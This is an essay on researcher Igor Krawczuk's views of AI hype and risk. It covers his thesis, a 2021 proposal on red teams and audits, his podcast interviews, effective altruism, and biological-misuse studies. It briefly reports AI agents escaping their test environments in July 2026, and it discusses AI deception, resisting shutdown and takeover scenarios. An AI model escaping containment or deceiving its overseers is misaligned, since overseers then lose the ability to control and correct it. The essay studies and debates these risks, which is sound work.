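# Igor Krawczuk on AI hype and AI risk, 2023 to 2026

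## Who Igor Krawczuk is and where he has discussed AI risk

Igor Krawczuk is a machine learning researcher with a doctorate from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. He and Jacob Haimes host muckrAIkers, a podcast about AI hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence and often profit the people who make them. He doubts many of the claims AI companies make about their products, and many of those made by people who expect AI to wipe out humanity. He treats the risks of AI largely as an old problem of politics and power. His technical research is on neural networks that generate graphs, intended for designing electronic circuits.

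### Research at EPFL

Krawczuk worked in LIONS, Volkan Cevher's laboratory. Cevher and the microelectronics engineer Yusuf Leblebici supervised his thesis, which Krawczuk defended on 12 July 2024.

In *Graph generative deep learning models with an application to circuit topologies*, Krawczuk (2024) set out to make such models work on larger graphs. A graph here is a set of nodes joined by edges, and a circuit can be represented as one, with components as nodes and wires as edges. When he began, the best methods could learn graphs of a few dozen nodes at most, while even a toy circuit has hundreds. A second problem is that the nodes of a ten-node graph can be numbered in more than 3.6 million ways, and a network that treats each numbering as a different graph wastes most of its computation. Krawczuk therefore kept to "permutation equivariant" networks, in which renumbering the input nodes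 renumbers the output in the same way and changes nothing else.

His first method, GG-GAN, pairs a network that generates graphs with a second one that learns to distinguish them from real examples. It was fast and could generate graphs with hundreds of nodes, but it offered no easy way to compute a given graph's probability, which is useful for steering other learning systems. *DiGress* (2022), a paper he wrote with colleagues at EPFL, provided a way to do this. It presents a diffusion model, in which a network learns to reverse the step-by-step corruption of training graphs. Earlier diffusion models for graphs added continuous noise, and one of them then had to apply a cut-off to decide which edges existed. DiGress was the first to use discrete node and edge types throughout. Its graphs were much more faithful, but generation was slow and the computation required grew with the square of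 the graph's size. The last part of the thesis reduces this computation by using the way circuits divide into functional groups.

Krawczuk builds generative models himself, though his are far smaller and more specialised than the language models that the AI debate is mostly about.

### The dispute he entered

Much of that argument is about priorities. One camp puts existential risk first, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its members usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their main technical worry is alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. David Krueger, a computer scientist formerly at Cambridge who helped establish the UK's AI Safety Institute, believes that extinction is "more likely than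 not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* Much of the money for research on existential risk has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

A second camp gives priority to near-term harms, the damage AI systems already do, such as unfair automated decisions or harm to vulnerable users. Many researchers who study these harms meet at FAccT, a yearly conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Relations between the camps were poor in 2023. In May of that year, two safety researchers, Alan Chan and Max Kaufmann, talked about the rift on Michaël Trazzi's *The Inside View*, a podcast about existential risk from AI. They discussed whether tests for dangerous behaviour would persuade anyone at FAccT, and whether the attention to immediate harms might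 be a rejection of speculative claims. They also discussed frustration at the lack of connections between the two communities.

A third view is that both camps believe the companies' advertising. On this view, people who warn that a chatbot will soon outwit its makers or do everybody's job have accepted the makers' account of how capable it is, and their warnings help to sell the product. Haimes and Krawczuk gave the idea a chapter, called "Crit Hype", in a 2026 episode that ranks the various kinds of AI enthusiast, according to the Kairos.fm listing. The idea is useful as a warning about incentives, but it doesn't show that the companies' claims are false, because a company can profit from a true claim. Whether a claim is true depends on what the system can do.

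Krawczuk sympathizes with the second and third of these positions. He also asks for a threat model grounded in empirical work, which people in any camp could provide. A threat model states who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. Claims like "AI might kill everyone" or "AI is biased" are not threat models because they leave out these details.

### Interviews and podcasts

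His first long public discussion of the subject appeared on 5 February 2023 as episode 99 of Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a podcast on AI research. In the 100-minute recording, Tim Scarfe interviewed him and Carla Zoe Cremer, who had co-written the paper *Democratizing Risk* and criticised effective altruism in an article for Vox. Cremer's paper and article each have a chapter in MLST's *#99* (2023), and the main argument is credited to both guests in the notes, so the views in the episode can't all be attributed to Krawczuk.

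Trazzi's episode list for The Inside View from November 2022 to August 2024 contains no conversation with Krawczuk, though people sometimes place this interview on the show. In March 2026, the August 2024 episode was still the newest in Trazzi's feed.

The second interview, *Scaling Democracy w/ (Dr.) Igor Krawczuk*, dates from 2024, shortly before he finished his doctorate, and the show notes call him "the almost Dr. Igor Krawczuk". Haimes conducted it for his own podcast, Into AI Safety. It lasts almost three hours, and its chapter topics include alignment, threat models, the meaning of "open source" in AI, the open release of models, and the history of ideas about intelligence and eugenics. Haimes added 115 further links to the notes, which give some background to Krawczuk's views and range from an investigation of a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam to Thomas Piketty's economics and a textbook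 on convex optimisation.

Haimes and Krawczuk started *muckrAIkers* that autumn. The early episodes, from October and November 2024, mostly examine one piece of news in detail, such as OpenAI's funding round, the release of a Claude model that could operate a computer, or press reports that scaling had stopped producing worthwhile gains. The show then widened its range, and by March 2026 it had published 22 episodes, including one on the AI provisions in Donald Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" and one on AI's effects on the economy. Seven more have followed, including one on the AI agents that escaped their test environments in July 2026. The latest is about mathematicians' anger over OpenAI's work in their field.

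The podcast is by far the largest record of what he thinks, but it needs careful reading because most of the episode notes give both hosts' views jointly. A few give them separately. The most important of these is from 12 January 2026, when Haimes and Krawczuk discussed how a new release of the coding tool Claude Code had changed Krawczuk's mind about the usefulness of such tools. According to the same notes, he had been the more sceptical of the two.

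### The 2021 paper on trustworthy AI development

Before any of these recordings, Krawczuk co-authored a set of practical proposals, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), in the journal Science. It condensed and updated *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by 59 authors. The Science paper has twelve authors, and Krawczuk is in the second of two groups whose members contributed equally.

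His co-authors show that the camps were not entirely separate. They include David Krueger, two people who worked at OpenAI, and the lead author, Shahar Avin, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Krueger and Markus Anderljung declared funding from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, while Krawczuk's funding came from the European Research Council.

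According to the paper, more than 80 organisations had adopted principles for ethical AI by 2019. These documents promise safety, privacy, fairness and accountability, but leave what the paper calls a gap between the "what" and the "how". A company can publish its principles and ignore them, and outsiders have no good way of finding out. The experts who know a system best often work for its developer and may have little incentive to look for problems. The paper's aim was to let developers earn trust, "if they are trustworthy", through conduct that others can verify.

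They also distinguished trust in machines, which depends mainly on competence and reliability, from trust in people and institutions, which also depends on their motives. They left motives mostly outside the scope of their mechanisms, but motives are a major subject of Krawczuk's later work on the podcast muckrAIkers. In *Understanding AI World Models w/ Chris Canal*, Haimes says one purpose of the podcast is to give a better understanding of the motivations behind AI developments.

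Avin and colleagues proposed seven mechanisms. Four improve what happens inside a company, and the first of these is the red team, a group of professionals who study a system as an attacker would so that the developer can repair the weaknesses they find. Large laboratories already had red teams in 2021, but there was no community of red-teamers who shared their experience across companies. They might share it through an independent third party, since direct cooperation between competitors can run into antitrust law. The earlier report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, warned that sharing methods could also create a false sense of security, because everybody might miss the same flaws.

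By early 2024, developers were commissioning outside experts for this work, as *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes, but they usually chose the experts themselves. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that a company that picks its own examiners can capture the examination or limit it to the questions the company already had in mind.

Audit trails are the second internal mechanism. A developer records where its training data came from and what its risk assessments found before release, in a standard form that others can read later. The other two mechanisms are technical. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produced a given output, and the paper called for common standards for such explanations, partly because developers could otherwise reassure people with misleading ones. Privacy-preserving machine learning includes methods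 such as federated learning, which trains a shared model while the raw data stay on users' devices.

The remaining three mechanisms bring in outsiders. In a third-party audit, an auditor sees material that the company cannot publish, such as private user data, and then either vouches for the company's claims or releases the information in anonymous or aggregated form. Cryptographic techniques can sometimes let the auditor verify a claim without seeing the underlying data. Avin and colleagues required that the public have reason to trust the auditors and that a failed audit have meaningful consequences. The second condition is harder to meet because somebody with power over the company has to act on what the audit finds. Avin and colleagues acknowledged the need for a wider enforcement system but did not design one.

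Bounties come from computer security. Software companies once treated outsiders who found flaws as enemies, but many later began paying them for their discoveries, which gave the companies time to fix a flaw before it became public. The paper proposed the same arrangement for bias and safety problems in AI systems, where most knowledge of harms came from academics and journalists who had poor access and often hostile relations with the developer. Twitter had tried this in July 2021, when it offered rewards to researchers who could find bias in its image-cropping algorithm.

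This idea spread quickly. Google and Microsoft had AI bug bounties by 2023, and *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* called them increasingly common at large companies. Their benefits are less certain. When OpenAI invited the public to submit problems, it reported few discoveries that its internal red teams had not already made, though according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* the exercise did show which routes of attack were most common. This is one company's account of its own programme, and it fits the view that bounties supplement internal testing. The Science paper had likewise insisted that bounties must not shift the burden away from developers.

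Last, the paper discusses sharing incidents. Everyone would learn from a common record of failures, but a developer that reports its own damages its reputation and has no assurance that competitors will do the same, so each has reason to keep quiet. The law can solve this by making reports compulsory. Short of that, the paper suggested anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party and pointed to the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI was then running as an experiment, using public sources and reports from developers. Just over two years later, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* described the same database as a collection of news stories and called the standardised documentation of AI harms "nascent". Press reports are useful, but they contain only what journalists have found out, and the earlier proposal was meant to collect failures that companies know about and the public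 does not.

Avin and colleagues noted that the EU's proposed AI regulation already included part of the programme, namely incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors, but they did not list bounties or a shared community of red teams. The EU adopted the regulation in 2024 as the AI Act. The bounties that Google and Microsoft later offered were the companies' own programmes.

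## The February 2023 interview: AI risk as a problem of politics and power

Three months before the interview appeared, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and effective altruism lost one of its largest funders. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away nearly all his money. In May 2022 William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founding figure of the movement, put that fortune at $24 billion, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). By late November it was close to zero. Some of the money had gone into politics. A committee Bankman-Fried set up gave $11 million in support to a congressional candidate in Oregon who had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, MIT Technology Review reported in *Inside effective altruism* (2022) a month before the bankruptcy.

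Scarfe spent much of his introduction summarising Cremer's Vox article about the FTX affair. He told listeners that the words were hers and that he had no stake in the movement, though he thought it had "an air of elitism and grandiosity". FTX is easy to interpret politically, since it involved people with a lot of money and few controls on how they used it, and the guests wanted to interpret AI the same way.

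### Alignment as an old problem

According to the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *X-Risk, Governance, Effective Altruism* (2023), both guests see AI risk as a long-standing political problem of who holds power and who controls it, for which there are "known solutions". They also want threat models to rest on empirical work. Krawczuk had argued in a draft essay, *Why I Do Not Worry About AGI Risk*, that alignment is either a non-problem or the same as problems that economists and political scientists already study. Scarfe summarised the draft on air.

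One of these is the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone delegates a task to a person who knows more about it and has their own interests, as shareholders do when they hire a manager. Another is social choice, turning many people's conflicting preferences into one decision. Krawczuk also lists corporate governance, the rules that keep a company's managers accountable.

A developer who trains a system to do what users want is like a principal with an agent they can't fully observe. When users disagree, somebody has to decide whose wishes the system will follow, and that is a social choice. If a company makes the decision alone, the public needs a way to hold it accountable. Societies have contracts, audits, liability law and elections for these purposes, so on this view most of the remaining work is to apply them. The outside audits and incident reports that Krawczuk had proposed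 with Avin and colleagues are tools of the same kind.

The comparison is convincing about whose values count, because engineering can't settle that question. It is less convincing about the agent itself. Economists rarely model delegation to an agent more intelligent than its principal, and they usually assume that the principal knows roughly what the agent wants, so that a bonus or the threat of dismissal will work. The developer of a neural network, however, is still trying to find out what goals, if any, the system has.

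Krawczuk returned to the technical side in his closing statement. The published transcript excerpts from Machine Learning Street Talk number the speakers instead of naming them, but the one who mentions "my lab" and "my PI" is almost certainly Krawczuk, since Cremer was a doctoral student in psychology. He said the framing of AI risk as a technical problem was overblown. According to him, the most competent researchers he knew saw technical problems to solve and didn't worry about them, and his own laboratory worked on robustness, safety and fairness by making small improvements with existing tools. He was glad that the people who discuss alignment on the web forum LessWrong took the matter more seriously than he did, but he complained that they had accepted the hype that AI is "something different".

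He admitted he was biased towards his own lab, and this account comes from a small circle of people. Krueger, his co-author on the Science paper, works in the same field and is far more worried.

One difficulty with demanding empirical threat models is that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late for anyone to act on it. Scarfe's podcast took this up again in July 2024, in *How seriously should we take AI X-risk?*, with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. Governments still have to set priorities, though, and they spend little effort on risks without evidence, such as alien invasions. A workable version of the rule would require evidence about the individual steps of a threat model, because researchers can test in advance whether a system deceives its overseers or resists being switched off.

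### Superintelligence and scale

Before the main discussion, Scarfe played clips from other interviews, including one in which the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi worried that AI would devalue human skills and reduce human responsibility and control little by little. Scarfe presented Floridi as an ally of Cremer who sees a classical governance problem where others see a superintelligence problem.

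A later part of the conversation compares "Singularitarians", who expect a superintelligence, with "AItheists", who doubt that machines will ever be truly intelligent. Krawczuk said that people could once get by without reading, and later without knowing anything about computers, but that both skills became necessary for full participation in society. He expected control over one's personal data to become necessary too, and said the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had arrived "just in time". In his view, people like to think they live at the end of history, with either utopia or disaster to follow, but lawsuits, regulation and political debate usually follow instead. He argued that anyone who insists this time is different is doing the companies' marketing for them.

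His examples show that societies adapt to powerful technologies, often slowly and through dull procedures. But books and computers remained tools that people controlled. People who fear a loss of control have in mind systems that pursue goals by themselves, and the history of literacy is of little use for understanding those.

The episode has a chapter on whether scale makes a difference, which Scarfe set up with a clip of Ethan Caballero, a researcher he called a "scaling maximalist" and contrasted with Krawczuk. Caballero expected progress to continue until something physical ran short. He thought computing power would be the limit for text until some time between the mid-2020s and the mid-2030s, and for video until at least the 2040s. After that, the limit would be data. He thought alignment was more complicated because it also depends on how fast people can tell the machine what they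 prefer. If he is right about that, scale does change the problem, even if the principle of supervision is an old one, because supervision falls behind when developers buy more computers but people can't read and judge any faster.

### "Democratising Risk"

Of the two guests, Cremer had the more developed theory. She set it out in *Democratising Risk*, which she wrote with Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk while she was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They first posted the paper in December 2021. Cremer and Kemp (2021) agree that scholars should study human extinction, but they criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider the field's founding and still dominant school.

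Cremer and Kemp trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in exploring ways of being that go beyond the human. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermists hold that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long run. Together, these beliefs make the loss of a vast technological future the worst thing that could happen. Cremer and Kemp point out that under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war.

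Scarfe and his guests also discussed consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If the future might hold 10^54 people, almost any probability of saving it has an enormous expected value, and Bostrom concluded that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody knows the probabilities and that the numbers make private moral choices look like measurements. They also doubt that many people share the premises, citing a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists.

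Their second criticism concerns method. Books on existential risk tend to list hazards such as pandemics, asteroids and AI, and discuss whether each could kill everyone. Climate scientists also examine how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what new dangers the response creates. Cremer and Kemp give the example of spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. The spraying looks harmless if the only test is whether it could cause extinction. But if a war or a solar flare stopped it for years, the warming it had prevented would arrive all at once. A list with separate entries for climate and war would leave out this combined danger.

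They apply the same criticism to AI. The argument that AI could cause extinction depends on machines that nobody has built, and they suspect that AI ranks high as a risk partly because nobody can rule out a speculative mechanism. They also see an unstated assumption that technology develops on its own and that nobody can stop it. They cite the 1976 convention on environmental warfare as a counterexample, because it seems to have curtailed research on weather modification as a weapon. The precedent shows that states can hold back, though weather control never looked nearly as profitable as AI.

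Efforts to prevent extinction could also be dangerous. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers they then kept, and extinction is the largest emergency anyone can invoke. Bostrom has discussed having officials monitor every citizen through a wearable tag with cameras and microphones, in case a future invention makes mass destruction easy. Cremer and Kemp think scholars who publish such ideas in policy journals could help bring about the dystopias they fear.

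Cremer and Kemp's paper differs from Krawczuk's position on how dangerous AI is, and someone could accept all of its politics while being more worried about AI than he was. He doubted that losing control of an AGI was plausible at all, or that it could do enough damage to count as an existential risk. Cremer and Kemp call the development of advanced AI "a particularly existentially risky course of action", and they criticize the field for recommending research on aligned AGI when it could have recommended delay, a moratorium or democratic control.

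### The Vox article and the lessons of FTX

Cremer's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) is partly a memoir. In 2018, as a biology student, she accepted a flight to Oxford for a trial with Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and gave up on the idea halfway through the day. In February 2022 she spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing that the effective altruism movement should report conflicts of interest, reward whistleblowers and people who disagreed with its leaders, depend less on its own donors, and put some grants under democratic control. That August she complained to The New Yorker that Bankman-Fried had too much influence, according to The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*. She writes that the movement's members left 253 comments on *Democratising Risk* and adopted none of her suggestions.

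Cremer blames what happened on a reliance on well-meaning individuals where institutions were needed. She doesn't blame longtermism or utilitarianism. People will be wrong about whom to trust, and a good institution lets them be "wrong safely". The movement's members often deferred to a few senior figures, and some told her privately that they were afraid to criticise those figures in public.

She also describes what she calls the optimisation curse, which is that any measure of doing good is slightly off, and the error matters more the harder people optimise for the measure. She finds it curious that a community so alarmed about this problem in AI failed to guard against it in itself. The parallel also counts against the interview's thesis, because if harder optimisation makes a small error in the target more dangerous, then a very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal is a worse problem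 than a weak machine with the same goal.

Effective altruists argued over the article on their forum, in a thread that Griffes (2023) started, titled *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, replied that Sequoia, SoftBank and Temasek had billions at stake, examined FTX and still missed what was happening, so it was odd to expect charity workers to do better. Griffes answered that those investors had been rushing to compete for a deal, while prominent effective altruists had mentored Bankman-Fried for years. Kulveit seems right about ordinary grant recipients, but Griffes seems right about the people close to Bankman-Fried. Cremer's proposal to reward whistleblowers would have been most useful with those people, since they were the ones who might have had something to report.

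### Deliberation and the pooling of judgements

Both guests propose deliberative democracy as the remedy, in which citizens weigh evidence and arguments together before they decide. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary people to examine any policy meant to reduce existential risk, because those people would bear the consequences. Cremer's examples in Vox include a permanent citizens' assembly on climate in Brussels and the Taiwanese government's experiments with online debate. One platform she names is Polis, where thousands of participants can vote on short statements written by other participants. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements with support across the groups. Whoever decides which statements people see has some power over the result, and the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk add the condition that citizens must be able to see how such algorithms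 work.

Cremer and Kemp give two theoretical reasons to expect good decisions from this. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page showed, in a theorem and in simulations, that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group whose members are individually better. The political theorist Hélène Landemore built on their work to argue that inclusive democracies will on average choose better than a wise few. In Hong and Page's model, one member can continue where another gets stuck, and all members recognise a better solution when they see it, but citizens who disagree about values may not.

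A small example shows why pooling reduces error. Suppose five residents of a town estimate how many homes a flood would damage. The true figure is 100, and they guess 70, 90, 105, 115 and 130. Their guesses are off by 18 homes on average, but the mean guess is 102, which is off by only 2, because the low guesses cancel most of the error in the high ones.

Now suppose all five have read the same alarming report, which adds 25 to each guess. They say 95, 115, 130, 140 and 155. The average individual error is 29, and the group's mean of 127 is wrong by 27. Averaging the guesses barely reduces the error, because most of them are now too high.

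If each of n people has a typical error σ, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). When σ is 20, averaging a hundred people with independent errors reduces the error to 2. With a correlation of only 0.25, the error falls to about 10, and averaging a million people would barely reduce it further.

FTX fits the second case. Investors and charities were reassured by one another's confidence, so they shared the same error, and a vote among them would have confirmed it. In her closing remarks, Cremer hoped that algorithms would complement people by having different biases. That is reasonable, but AI tools can also produce shared errors. If every citizen in an assembly asks the same language model to explain the issue, its mistakes will have the same effect as the alarming report. An organiser could reduce the damage by collecting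 private judgements before the discussion and by using several unrelated models.

Cremer says that hundreds of successful experiments support inclusive decision-making. Climate assemblies have produced detailed and ambitious recommendations, but these are better evidence that citizens can do the work than that they get it right, because nobody has a known correct climate policy to check them against. Voting on grants also has a drawback for a funder seeking neglected causes, which wants projects that most people would pass over. Cremer asks for years of trials to find out which procedures work. She also concedes that standard safeguards are not enough, since Enron's managers evaded its thorough rules on conflicts of interest. Her position is more cautious than that of the show notes, which refer to "known solutions".

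### Whether institutions can restrain a machine

Courts and regulators can restrain people and firms because they can punish them and, with some effort, understand them. They can threaten managers with prison and companies with fines, and investigators can read the documents both leave behind. Neither can copy itself to another country overnight. A court might have no threat that would deter a capable AI system with the wrong goals, and the system's developers might not be able to tell what it was doing. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked on Clearer Thinking whether it even makes sense to talk of controlling a superintelligence. He treats the concentration of power in the hands of whoever owns one as a separate concern, so on his account solving that political problem would not solve the problem of control.

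The requirement of understanding is the easier one to check against current systems. In an April Gresham College lecture, Jones (2026) argued that people cannot govern a system unless they can read its training data, reasoning and behaviour. A bank auditor can usually rely on the ledgers meaning what they appear to mean, but nobody can yet promise that for the inside of a large neural network.

In 2023 Krawczuk rejected the premise because he did not find the loss of control plausible. That position became harder to maintain when AI agents escaped their test environments in July 2026. The escape was a loss of control in the plain sense, but it was very far from an existential catastrophe, so it does not refute the other half of his claim, that such a loss would not be large enough to threaten humanity. The incident also gives his side some support, because a company had built and started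 the agents, and a regulator can fine a company. Regulating the company works as long as people can find the agents and stop them.

A better defence of the guests appeared in a comment on *The bullseye framework*, an essay against predictions of AI doom. The commenter argued that a rogue agent's chance of taking over depends on how capable it is relative to everyone else, including other AI systems, so the main danger is capability concentrated in few hands. If that is right, much of the safety problem is about the distribution of power, and competition law or public ownership might reduce the risk as much as alignment research. The argument assumes that the other AI systems would side with people. Some technical researchers have also shifted their attention toward governance. A guest on Liron Shapira's podcast, who had started out in alignment and interpretability, came to think in 2022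 and 2023 that good governance might be a tighter bottleneck than technical tools.

Even people who share the political diagnosis now question whether the old remedies will last. Strikes and tax revolts put pressure on rulers because rulers need workers and taxpayers. A guest of Zershaaneh Qureshi pointed out that the checks on power developed over centuries "to work at human speeds", and that somebody with a vast AI workforce might go around them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, discussed with Robert Wiblin the thesis that democracy may be brief if AI can do all human work. He compared the public's prospects to those of the English aristocracy, which had land and connections when industrialisation began but still missed out on most of the new wealth. These are arguments more than findings, but they count against calling the solutions "known".

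MacAskill, to whom Cremer had brought her reforms in 2022, has since adopted a pooling argument of his own. In another interview with Wiblin, he said that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian but several are unlikely all to do so, which makes it safer for a coalition to run an AGI project than for one country. If five democracies each had an independent one in ten chance of failing, all five would fail once in 100,000 cases. But the failures may not be independent. If the same AI systems let every government replace its soldiers and officials, the risk for the whole coalition could rise towards one in ten.

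## Present harms and extreme scenarios: his arguments of 2024 and 2025

Haimes published his long interview with Krawczuk on 3 June 2024, sixteen months after the conversation with Cremer and Scarfe. By then the argument about AI risk had become more specific. Researchers had begun to test whether chatbots could help somebody plan a biological attack, and governments were considering whether companies should be free to publish their models. The interview covered both subjects after a long discussion of alignment.

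### What alignment means to him

Krawczuk's view of alignment draws partly on examples of systems that millions of people already use. The reading list that Into AI Safety published with the interview follows the order of the conversation, and its entries on alignment run from social choice theory to YouTube. One covers SlateQ, a method for choosing sets of recommendations by their effect on a viewer's long-term engagement. Others investigate whether YouTube's recommendations drew viewers towards the far right. That suspicion can be stated as a threat model in which a company that earns money from attention trains a system to hold attention, and the system learns to recommend extreme videos because they keep people watching.

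The evidence for the last step is mixed. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, one of the listed papers, found that many people who commented on far-right channels had earlier commented on milder ones. Chen and colleagues (2023) later tracked what people watched and found that extremist videos mostly reached viewers who already subscribed to such channels or held resentful views. Recommendations were probably a smaller cause than the critics assumed.

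The list also contains *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Krueger co-wrote. In its best-known experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. It had kept its skill at jumping over obstacles but had learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. Economists and political scientists could not have fixed the agent, and its behaviour is a small piece of evidence for the threat model that Krawczuk finds implausible.

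He doesn't dismiss everyone who worries about extinction. The notes quote him calling Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, "one of my favs from that crowd". They also include a source he chose on what Hendrycks gets wrong about evolution. Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies would favour selfish and deceptive AI systems, much as natural selection favours organisms that spread.

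By autumn 2025 Krawczuk was more hostile. In muckrAIkers' *AI Safety for Who?* he said that alignment wrongly pictures a language model as an intelligence whose values somebody has to align with human ones. He prefers to think of it as a very useful autocomplete. The threat models he accepts in that episode mainly concern companies that build addictive interfaces, collect details of people's private lives and push chatbots on users who need a therapist. He has some respect for Stop AI, a group that pickets AI companies' offices because it fears AGI, though he doubts that the protests achieve much.

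Others in the field have reached similar priorities. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, fears a handful of companies with extremely powerful AI and is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence. He told Shapira that he would prefer less research on alignment.

### Pascal's mugging

The reading list's section "Pascal's Mugging and Risk" covers a puzzle named after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God. An unarmed stranger asks you for $10 and promises to use secret powers to save a million lives in return. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion. The expected number of lives saved is then 1,000,000 × 0.000000000001, or one millionth of a life, so you keep your money. He then raises his promise to a billion billion lives. The expected number is now a million, and by the same arithmetic you should pay him.

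He gave up nothing by promising more. Anyone who decides by multiplying probabilities by stakes can be swayed by whoever promises the most, unless the probability they assign to a promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Critics see the same flaw in Bostrom's argument from the vast number of people who might live in the future. The reading list includes the puzzle alongside a film about "meme stocks" and slides on people's preference for bets with a small chance of a huge gain.

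The usual reply is that the probabilities aren't tiny. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The researcher known as davidad has lowered his estimate to the same figure, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. Aviation regulators take even one-in-a-million risks seriously without being accused of falling for Pascal's mugging.

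With numbers this large, the expected benefit of reducing the risk is substantial even without counting future generations. Suppose the risk is 5%, eight billion people are alive, and a research programme would remove one thousandth of the risk. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.001 × 8 billion, or 400,000 lives. If the risk were one in a million, it would be eight lives. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose blog is also on the reading list, argues that advocates overestimate existential risk and its importance, partly because of their assumptions about population. He discussed those assumptions in Bio(un)ethical's *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*. His objection about population weakens calculations that count 10^54 future people, but it does not affect the 400,000 figure, which counts only people alive now.

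A sceptic can still ask where the 5% comes from. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy, and that estimates should start from the base rate of human extinction, which is zero. That base rate is weak evidence, though, because no species can record its own extinction. The essay relies on the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a tournament on this question that Tetlock helped run. Experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%.

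Those groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight and barely changed after months of debate. Even the lower estimate is thousands of times higher than one in a million. Shapira and the programmer Casey Muratori have since debated whether a risk of 0.1% would be acceptable. Their dispute is about how much danger people should tolerate and has little to do with Pascal's mugging.

The Pascal's mugging objection still has some force against particular grants. A donor needs to know how much a project would change the risk, and estimates of that are usually less certain than estimates of the risk itself. A voter's chance of deciding a national election may also be tiny, but it can be estimated from polls and past results. Nobody has such data for a grant to an alignment researcher. Krawczuk's demand for empirical threat models is therefore a better argument than Pascal's mugging, and it applies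 whether someone estimates the risk at 5% or 0.1%.

People inside the industry make this demand too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, raise a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that they accepted only one kind of evidence. People who fear a takeover also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 specialists, many of whom named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to that view than expected.

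### Biological misuse and open models

Biology is a better test of the method because researchers could examine the steps separately. Haimes was interested in the subject before he heard Krawczuk's arguments on the show, and in November 2023 he discussed his own proposal for a project on machine learning and engineered pandemics. The notes to the 2024 interview list eight papers and essays on AI and biology, some alarmed in tone and others dismissive.

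Two of the papers warning of danger, both from 2023, reported that people had obtained worrying information from language models. *Propaganda or Science*, also on the list, criticized both for having no comparison group that used only the internet. The information might have been just as easy to find with a search engine. The relevant measure for policy is the marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do.

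Two studies from January 2024 supplied the comparison. In one, Mouton, Lucas and Guest, working for the research institute RAND, had twelve teams plan a fictional biological attack. Each member had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts who graded the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

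OpenAI's larger trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

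These results favoured the sceptics until the models improved. Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote a test of practical virology. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small planning trial in which people with only the internet averaged 25% and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. The company released that model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help someone make a weapon.

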